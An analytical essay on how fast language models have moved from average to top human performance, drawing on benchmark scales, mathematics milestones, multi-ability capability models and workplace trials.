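Combining facts from different experts was harder. For example, a model might learn where a person was born from one expert and who governs that place from another, and then have to name the governor of the person's birthplace. On such questions the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a method that used simple shortcuts. Writing out the intermediate step raised its score to more than 60%. So a model can answer questions that none of its sources could, at least when the pieces are all in the data. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of entirely new skills, which an AI would need to go far beyond people.

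### Has progress slowed down?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Ruthenis that the measurements show no slowdown. When developers use computing power well, each tenfold increase in it improves performance by about the same amount. Greenblatt saw the same steady trend, if anything steeper, after developers stopped relying mainly on bigger pretraining runs.

Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong comparison, because the striking thing is how quickly a single training run takes a model from nothing to roughly human ability. But the logarithmic relationship can produce that pattern by itself. If it also holds within a run, and the run lasts 100 days on the same computers, the model will gain as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100, and another gain of that size would take until day 1,000. Progress in any such run looks fast at first and then slow, whether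 the run ends at human level or far below it.

Greenblatt's reply doesn't fully refute the argument. Using computing power well includes switching to a new method when the old one stops working. Returns from training on human text could have fallen, as Ruthenis described, while reinforcement learning kept the overall trend line straight.

A remaining worry is that reinforcement learning is much less efficient than pretraining. The forum essay *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that pretraining gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives it only after the model has written a whole answer, which is marked right or wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this makes reinforcement learning between a thousand and a million times less efficient. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's models to show that letting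 a model think a hundred times as long when it answers improves it about as much as ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases in training had been practical only because developers started with very little of it, and Ord expected them to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers the most direct test of whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI, a research group, used four measures:

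- its own index of general capability, which combines many tests
- the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, which is how long a task takes a person if models succeed at it half the time
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems

For each measure, the researchers fitted the early data with eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Time horizons grow exponentially, so they used the logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

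Progress had clearly accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and began to appear in 2024. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

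This is poor evidence for a general stall at human level. Progress sped up when developers changed their methods, as it had in Go when AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. Epoch AI can't tell which change was responsible, because within the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. The analysis appeared only about six months after Ord's forecast, which is too soon to settle it.

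The bigger limitation is that the three measures that accelerated cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Each kind of training DeepSeek used mostly improved what it rewarded. The version trained only on checkable problems was good at mathematics but limited at writing and open-ended questions, so Guo and colleagues added more stages. One stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users would prefer, only from 50% to 56%. The final stage, which also trained on preferences, raised AlpacaEval from 62% to 88% and AIME by less than 2 points.

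Developers can replace human raters with another language model, which *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes as the usual approach when no automatic check exists. This makes ratings cheap, but the judging model also learned largely from human text and preferences, so it may share people's blind spots. If it rates a piece of work as better than people can recognize, they have no easy way to tell whether it is right.

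Theoretical physics contains both kinds of work. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best AI systems now match world experts at calculations with definite answers. But a calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In the group's experience, AI systems concentrate on details that physicists find uninteresting when asked to propose new problems, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. They say they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

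Training continues to reward improvement above human level on tasks with a reliable automatic check, and measured progress on these tasks has sped up. No comparable record exists for choosing research questions, writing well or giving good advice. Models might surpass the best people at these too, if what they learn from checkable problems carries over or if people can judge work much better than they can produce it. Otherwise, progress could slow near the level of the people or models judging the work.

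## How fast have language models crossed the human range?

Language models took about four years to go from average human performance to the best human performance at solving set problems in mathematics. According to one forecast, they will take nearly five years to cross the same range in technical subjects in general, finishing in October 2027. Chess programs took at least ten times as long as either, while some readers of Yudkowsky's drawing expected the crossing to take only weeks or months.

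### People as extra test-takers

Chess programs and people once played each other, which put both on one rating scale. Language models and people mostly take tests instead, and a test is useful for comparing models only for a short time. At first every model scores close to zero, and a year or two later every model scores close to 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many tests into a single scale. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each test one number for its difficulty, D. Epoch AI's summary of the paper compares the capability number to a chess player's Elo rating. The expected score on a test is

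score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is the test's slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Statistical software then finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added people to this scale by treating groups of humans as extra models. It collected human scores from published studies and sorted them into four main groups.

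| Group | Who is in it | Capability | When models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | people with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists in the subject | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | elite performers, or the best result on record | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

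Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain experts. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, slightly below the 2.97 scored by a committee of experts.

On this scale, a domain expert with a PhD is halfway between the average human and the top performer, 1.99 points from each. Yudkowsky's drawing placed the village idiot and Einstein too close together to show gaps this large.

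The human range is 3.98 points wide. Models gained about 0.82 points a year, so crossing it takes a little under five years, or 29 months for each half.

The two halves take equally long because the lab drew a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date and read off where the line met each human level. The lab therefore assumed a steady pace within the human range. We can use the dates to estimate how long the crossing takes, but not to tell whether progress speeds up or slows down during it.

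*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* also gives some independent support for a straight line. It uses ability scores for 21 language models on separate scales and finds almost only linear trends. Models passed good 13-to-14-year-old students, roughly the top fifth of that age group, in 2023–2024 wherever the comparison was possible. By 2024–2025 they knew enough for most questions that need graduate-level knowledge. But Epoch AI's curve-fitting found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. If so, a line that includes earlier years may be too shallow.

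### How far to trust the human scores

Most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores each. The group of top performers has two. A mathematician with three Olympiad gold medals scored 90% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a top player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of working out where in the world a photograph was taken. These two people represent the best humans in every technical subject.

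The photograph test probably accounts for most of the result. The best models of 2025 scored well above 90% on MATH, so a score of 90% alone would have put the gold medallist below them. If the true level of the best humans is one point lower than 4.53, models will reach it about 15 months sooner. The researchers note that the lab's 95% interval for the forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, does not account for this uncertainty.

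The lower levels are also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, domain experts scored 81% in one study and 70% in another. If the test has a slope of 2, that difference amounts to 0.3 points, or four to five months of AI progress. Skilled generalists scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The questions were too hard for them, so we can learn very little from their score about how far below the experts they are.

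The researchers also chose the tests to suit the scale. They removed 8 of the 38, mainly common-sense tests and visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for models. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, partly because average people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts the hard ones. Removing the tests is reasonable for measuring technical skill, but the crossing dates then apply only to technical skill.

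A reader of the post objected that models can't have passed average humans, skilled generalists or experts, since all three are still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab agreed that its scores don't show that a model can replace anyone at work. It defended the narrower claim that real experts took these tests, with limited time, and scored lower than the leading models.

### Mathematics, from school problems to open ones

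Following one subject avoids some of these difficulties, because we can see which people and problems each date refers to. Mathematics has the fullest record.

Researchers introduced two of the standard maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, in 2021. GSM8K consists of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. GPT-3 could solve about a third of them after training on similar problems, whereas qualified human annotators solved 97%. GPT-4 reached 92% in 2023. On MATH, the best model of 2021 solved about 7% of the problems, while a computer science PhD student solved 40% and a Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist solved 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student's score in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 passed the gold medallist's in late 2024.

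Models went from the student's score to the medallist's in a little over two years. But someone who can solve every problem on a test may still lose 10% to careless mistakes, so o1's higher score doesn't show that it was a better mathematician than the medallist, and the Olympiad itself is a stronger test.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants under 20 six problems worth seven points each. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's best system scored 28 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. An OpenAI system also scored 35 in 2025. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, scored all 42 points, the first perfect score by an AI, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

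Huawei announced a perfect score in the same week. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants matched it, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An investor who gave the problems to four other leading systems said they all got full marks too. AI had therefore caught up with the best young competitors, but the exam can't show whether it had surpassed them because the maximum score is 42.

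Research-level problems leave models more room to improve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems written by professional mathematicians that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

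Part of the last jump came from repairs to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If it had been impossible to earn credit for any of those 19 problems in their original form, the maximum score on the old version would have been 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about 60% of that maximum. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain private.

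OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, which may have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro nevertheless solved a larger share of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had held back from OpenAI (55%) than of those OpenAI had access to (25%), though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

Steady progress can produce a rise from 5% to nearly 98% in 14 months, without any acceleration. Suppose a test has a slope of 5. By the formula above, a model will score about 8% when it is half a point below the test's difficulty and about 92% when it is half a point above. At 0.82 points a year, that improvement takes 15 months. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, scores will rise suddenly when models pass that level, whether it is below, within or above the human range.

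### Problems that nobody had solved

Performance is easier to compare on problems with known answers than on research. In September 2026 Epoch AI began testing models on 68 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had picked them as significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

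According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in separate attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The 3% score has a different human baseline from the 97.6% score, because Bloom chose only problems that no mathematician had solved. The best mathematician would presumably also fail at nearly all of them in the three days that each model had. The result shows that AI can't yet solve important open problems on demand, which humans have never been able to do either.

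On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

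Alpöge and Claude found the proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, moving from a simpler setting to another where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because Claude didn't guide the search, the proof is weaker evidence that AI alone has passed the best mathematicians. But it shows that Claude could contribute to work at the very top of the human range, where a 2022 model would have been useless.

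### The crossing time in mathematics

The crossing time depends on when we say it began and ended:

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| average human on the technical scale, December 2022 | perfect Olympiad score, July 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| the same | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 3 years 9 months |
| the same | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 3 years 11 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | about 6½ years |
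| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 2½ years |

The start of the crossing is less certain than its end. The December 2022 date is based on technical tests in general. GPT-3 is another possible starting point because it scored about 44% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam on which crowd workers averaged 35%. Yudkowsky has suggested GPT-4o as one of two candidates for the first model to reach the village idiot's level. These starting points all give a crossing time of two to seven years, compared with 49 years for chess and 30 for Go.

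Language models finished crossing the human range in mathematics about a year before the October 2027 forecast for top performers, and well before the interval's early limit of May 2027, whichever of the last three achievements marks the end of the range. One explanation is that models are further ahead in mathematics than in other subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 points on Epoch AI's mathematics index, 166 on its general index and 164 on software engineering.

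Those leads are equal to only a few months of progress, however. On the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released 14 months later, scores 150, a gain of about 17 points a year. If points on the two indexes are comparable, Astra's four-point lead in mathematics is about three months of progress. Overall progress had not sped up enough to explain the rest either, since the 16-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, or about 15 points a year.

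The most likely remaining explanation is that the forecast puts the best humans at the wrong level, at least for mathematics. Its top human level depends so heavily on one player of a photograph game that an error of a year would be unsurprising. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), uses four scales instead of one. By August 2026, it placed models above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but not at abstract puzzles.

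### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, Yudkowsky responded to a social media post that said his chart, with its tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein, had turned out completely wrong. He agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that this stretch made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

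Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had won the one clear bet his peers offered him on the subject, apparently his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, so the result favours Yudkowsky, but neither had expected it.

People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One critic, who had long considered the drawing the clearest case of him being wrong about AI, welcomed the admission. Another reader was puzzled, because they took the drawing to show how much room there is above Einstein, which nothing about language models could have refuted. The critic accepted this and apologised for reading a claim about speed into the drawing.

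Yudkowsky told the critic to take back the apology. In his 2025 concession, he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and he hadn't thought that the space above Einstein was in dispute. This clarification doesn't settle what his 2008 essay claimed, since the essay gives no dates, but it shows that he had expected AI to cross the range from village idiot to Einstein quickly.

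His defence is weaker than it looks because it treats a small share of the time as a small share of the progress, which is right only if AI improved at a constant rate. Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years, roughly the time from GPT-3's release to 2025. Developers spent far more money and used far more computing power in those five years than in the first fifty.

The share also depends on when we start counting. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018. The line through the best models reached the average human four and a half years later, and the Riemann proof followed just under four years after that. Counting from that first release, the human range takes up nearly half of the time so far. The 75-year figure includes decades of work on methods that language models don't use, much as the thirty years for Go include the decades before anyone combined search with neural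 networks.

### Whether a few years is fast

In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson around 2008, Yudkowsky defined a fast increase in AI capability as one that takes weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. Alexander illustrated a "hard takeoff" with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI took nearly four years to go from the level of the average human to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

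A former employee of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, recalled understanding him to mean days, weeks or months, and argued that many of that circle's predictions at the time depended on that timescale. By that standard, the crossing has been slow. In four years, developers can release several generations of models, and other people can use each one, find its faults and argue about the next.

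Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a few years is very little on the scale of history. One wrote that even ten more years, with another slump in AI research and two theoretical breakthroughs along the way, would look almost like a vertical line. That may be true of a graph covering several centuries, but at that scale the claim is nearly impossible to refute. A forecast of a quick crossing matters because people would have little time to react, and ten years would give them far more time than ten days.

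A better defence is that Yudkowsky's figures of weeks and hours referred to an AI that sharply increases its own capability, whereas people directed most of the work on the models of 2022 to 2026. If AI later takes over that work, progress could still be as fast as he described. The record of language models is evidence against a fast crossing caused by a narrow human range alone, but it is much weaker evidence about one caused by AI improving itself.

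Christiano instead defined slow takeoff economically, as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither doubling has happened. Some participants concluded that takeoff hasn't begun and that we can't infer its speed from the record so far. Others thought it had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with programs that are better than most people at some things and already speed up programming and mathematics.

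### Knowledge in place of intelligence

The record would also be weak evidence about Yudkowsky's drawing if test scores overstate how intelligent the models are. One participant suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. Language models have trained on far more text than anyone could read, including many examples of how to solve problems. This may have made a moderately intelligent system competitive with people.

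On that view, models have crossed the human range slowly because they have mostly been adding knowledge, and each addition improves performance only a little. A small gain in intelligence might still carry a model across the whole range, as in Yudkowsky's drawing. The argument resembles Ruthenis' claim that progress slowed when good human examples ran short, but it would apply even with unlimited examples.

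People learn from much less experience than programs do, which has been offered as evidence that programs are missing some ingredient of human learning. A person improves far more than a program from playing a thousand games of chess or Go. Another participant replied that developers have hardly tried to make game programs learn from few games, because the programs can so easily play more games against themselves. Larger networks also need fewer examples, and the networks that play games are roughly a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. So the gap in learning may reflect size and lack of effort more than a missing ingredient.

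The same participant doubted that intelligence can be separated from knowledge, since skill in one field often fails to carry over to another, even in brilliant people. Some Nobel laureates, for example, hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. If intelligence is largely a stock of problem-solving methods, then a model that has learned those methods is intelligent in the ordinary sense, and its scores reflect that intelligence.

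Another objection is that models may not yet have reached the bottom of the human range at whole jobs. In 2025 one participant asked whether any AI, working entirely on its own, was as good as the worst members of a profession. The answer seemed to be no for many professions, even where AI was better at most of the separate tasks. Therapy and tutoring looked like exceptions, because they need little computer use and no long projects. If the drawing is about whole jobs rather than tests, its prediction would remain untested in many fields until an AI can do the job as well as the weakest person in it.

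## Is there one human level or many?

The crossing dates for technical subjects depend on leaving out the tests that people find easy. With those tests included, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale ranked the average human above both skilled generalists and domain experts. That ranking of people can't be right, and its cause is a problem for any single scale that includes both people and machines.

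### Tests that are easy for people

The scale treats a test as difficult if AI models do badly on it, because models supply most of the scores. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 50% on both a picture-puzzle test and a science test, which gives both tests a difficulty of 2. If both have a slope of 2, an ordinary person who scores 88% on the puzzles gets a capability of 3, while an expert who scores 70% on the science test gets only 2.4. The expert might have done as well as the ordinary person on the puzzles, but never took them.

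The lab checked this explanation by filling in some of the missing scores with its own estimates. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. The average human was still too high, probably because the lab had no scores from average people on the hard tests.

Better data would not fully solve the problem. Human skills come in a fairly predictable order, so someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question about space or time. Models often reverse that order. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, whereas skilled generalists did no better than guessing on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The puzzles are clearly easier for people, but they have been harder for many models. A scale that gives each test a single difficulty therefore cannot fit both people and those models.

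The easy tests are also poor at measuring how much people differ. The best known is ARC-AGI, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder version, reports that very able people could solve over 97% of the original puzzles without much effort, so the original test can't show how far apart able people are. On the harder version, the average test-taker scores 60%, but a panel of people scores almost 100% between them. A model that scored 80% would be above human level if that means the average test-taker, but not if it means the panel.

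Models are catching up with people on such tests. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions and everyday problems about space, time and social situations. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the test's makers have crossed out their earlier claim that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

### Four abilities in place of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced its single scale with a model that has four. It works like this:

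1. Each test-taker, human or machine, gets four numbers, one for each ability.
2. Each test gets four positive weights, which set how much each ability counts on it, and one number for its difficulty.
3. To predict a score, the model multiplies each ability by its weight, adds up the results and subtracts the difficulty.
4. An S-shaped curve turns the total into a score. It starts from the score that guessing would give, which is 25% on an exam with four options.

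With θ for the abilities, w for the weights, d for the difficulty and g for the guessing score, this is

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)))

Suppose an AI has an ability of 2 in science and 0 in puzzles, and a person has the reverse. A science exam with four options per question has a weight of 1.5 on science, 0.1 on puzzles and a difficulty of 1. The AI's total is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a score of 91%, and the person's is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which gives 48%. On a puzzle test with the weights swapped and no chance of guessing right, the AI scores 31% and the person 88%, so a single ability scale can't produce both results.

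The lab used software to identify the four abilities from the pattern of scores, rather than choosing them in advance. It then named each ability after the tests that depend on it most.

| Ability | Tests that define it | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | science exams, FrontierMath | above every human group | already passed |
| Agentic tasks | long pieces of work, such as freelance projects | about level with skilled generalists | above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
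| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above the average human, below experts | level with domain experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering | early tests of reading and general knowledge | unknown, since these tests have no scores for the newest models | none |

A model with four abilities predicted scores the lab had held back much better than a model with one. In the one-ability model, AI reached the level of domain experts in May 2025. In the four-ability model, every AI since 2023 is above the experts in science, but the best AI won't match them at puzzles until 2027. That four-year gap is nearly as long as AI took to cross the whole human range in the one-ability model.

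AI models' lead over human experts in science is less impressive than it looks. On a test of chemistry knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the best model scored 81% and specialists with PhDs scored 43%. No chemist remembers all of chemistry, so a test that ranges across the field rewards recall. The lab itself says the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

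A bigger weakness is that the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test, or about six scores per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit so few scores equally well, and at first the software kept producing different sets of abilities. The lab got a stable set only by adding two assumptions. It required the estimates to rate experts at least as high as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as high as their members. It also favored estimates in which each new release in a family of AI models was better than the one before.

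The lab's own assumptions therefore partly determine the ordering of the human groups. This matters most for puzzle-solving, because the lab had no domain expert's score on any of the three tests that define that ability. The experts' lead over AI depends heavily on the assumption that they are at least as good as skilled generalists, who scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI. The assumption is plausible, but researchers could test it by giving the puzzles to a few dozen chemists for an afternoon.

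The lab had no human scores on the three tests that define agentic ability, so it is not surprising that four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on that ability. Those four runs fit the scores as well as the other six. In those runs, AI will soon be ahead of every human group at agentic tasks but is still behind the average human at puzzles. The forecasts in the table come from the six runs that agreed, and even their 95% intervals stretch several years further.

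### Right once and right every time

An average score can also hide unevenness within a single ability. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer (*Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question several times.

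*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models on the exam were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when a family of task variants counted only if the model was consistently right across the variants and repeated tries, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The five models reached 100% when they got repeated tries and needed to succeed only once, so they could do these tasks, but not reliably.

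A small error rate can produce a gap like this. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also make mistakes when they count mugs over and over, and not everyone is perfect at a task that most people can do. So a score of 86% isn't necessarily below the average person's.

The researchers also looked for weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to people. The exam therefore shows that leading models still have weak spots, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one.

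Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text and symbols. This looks more like one ability lagging behind the others than a general ceiling, which should have spread the errors more widely.

### Work that an employer would accept

Tests made up of set questions leave out much of what a job involves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human evaluators compare an AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The best models are about level with skilled generalists in agentic ability, which this test helps define, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on most projects.

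Epoch AI tried the same thing on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of the list it met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

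The items the models missed may be the hard ones, so their score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, a mistake that would require an employee to redo the work.

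The second round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Any manager would notice that difference, but the two models are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index, which reduces capability to one number.

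The trial is a little harder for AI than a fair sample of the staff's work. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. People will probably hand over tasks one at a time like this, as Hong and colleagues expect, once AI's work on each is good enough to use without repair.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls the present state of AI "jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This description fits Epoch AI's examples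 better than it fits the miscounted mugs.

### Averaging out in the human range

Uneven skills may explain why some AI systems took a long time to cross the human range, a possibility Alexander considered in his 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or with an animal running into the road. Its overall record might fall within the range of human drivers, even though it didn't drive like any of them. Similarly, for years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people were still better at parts of chess, and a person and a program working together could beat either alone.

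Alexander was sure that this happens but doubted that it explained enough, since it leaves open why skills far above ours and skills far below ours should so often average out to something within the human range. One reader suggested that we only hold contests in which both sides have a chance. Nobody organises a match between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or at charming voters. This explains well why so many of the comparisons we hear about are close, but not why chess programs took 49 years to get through the human range.

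The length of time AI takes to cross the human range is easier to explain if different skills cross at different times. Suppose a task needs ten skills. AI takes one month to go from the bottom of the human range to the top in each skill, but it enters the range in a new skill only every six months. The first crossing starts in month 0 and the last ends in month 55. For most of those four and a half years, AI is superhuman at some skills and subhuman at all the others. Its average still rises through the human range at a steady pace, much as chess ratings did.

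So a slow crossing at a complicated task doesn't prove that the human range is wide in each skill the task needs. Yudkowsky's drawing could be right about each of the ten skills and still give a bad forecast for the task. But there is little direct evidence that AI crosses the human range this quickly in real skills. Chess ratings measure results and don't separate calculation from judgement.

### Whether a single line is still useful

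Some people think humans and AI don't fit on one scale at all. A 2025 forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, argues this by describing a request to Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, which came back with 401. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. The writer couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities.

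The example became outdated when a commenter gave the task to OpenAI's o3 model and reported that it got the length exactly right. Another commenter thought the test was unfair because models handle tokens, not words, and compared it to asking a person to talk until they had said 269 words beginning with T. The author replied that the particular failure didn't matter, because the surprise was that models with such skills failed like this at all.

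A third commenter pointed out that animals have uneven skills too. A chimpanzee would beat an athletic man at choosing a route through the treetops, including the mental part of knowing which branches to avoid. If uneven skills mean that AI can't be placed on Yudkowsky's line, then the chimpanzee can't be either, and perhaps neither can people with savant abilities. I think this objection is hard to answer for anyone who wants to keep the animals on the line and remove only the machines.

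It is also unclear what a distance on the line would mean. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch AI's index, which rises in nearly a straight line, and METR's time horizons, which rise exponentially, show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every six months, it grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in two years. That growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis more than half of the rise comes in the last six months. Whether the curve bends near human level can therefore depend on which axis is used.

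Stretching the axis doesn't change the date when AI passes the average person or the date when it passes the best person, so the crossing time, the number of years between those dates, stays the same. The crossing time does depend on which skills we choose and how much weight we give each.

The best argument for keeping a single human-level line is that AI's skills, though uneven, tend to rise together. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index and three points behind it on software engineering. These leads amount to two or three months of progress at the recent pace. A model from two years earlier would be behind both at nearly everything. One commenter on the forum post expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would show the overall trend well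 enough. The post's author disagreed that it would, even in that case.

Both can be right, because the line is useful for some purposes and not others. Over a decade, it can show that AI is overtaking people in general. It doesn't show what AI can do in a given year, and it wrongly suggests that AI will one day match an ordinary person at everything. By the time AI's weakest skill reaches that level, most of its other skills will be far above it.

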